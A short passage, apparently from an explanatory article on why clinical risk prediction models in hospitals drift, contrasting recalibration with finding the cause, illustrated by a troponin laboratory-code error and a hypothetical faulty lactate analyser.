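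They also doubt that every hospital can recalibrate for itself. About 5,000 US hospitals have an intensive care unit, and many of these units have fewer than five beds. Knowing that a model fails because of a particular grading system would help all hospitals that use it, without new data from each.

Under this argument, a hospital can still change a dangerous model while it investigates, and Swaminathan and colleagues accept that even a partial explanation can guide an update. Some causes are quick to find and need no change to the model. At the Mayo Clinic, an apparent fall in troponin tests was caused by a new laboratory code, and Faust and colleagues fixed it by linking the code to the existing feature. They recommend ruling out such errors before considering retraining.

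At the lactate hospital, recalibrating to the new outcomes gives roughly the right risks whether the cause is the mix of admissions or a faulty analyser combined with more sepsis. However, the cause affects how long those risks stay right. If the analyser is faulty and the laboratory repairs it, a flagged patient's true risk becomes 51.4%, and the recalibrated model, which gives 44.5%, underestimates it.
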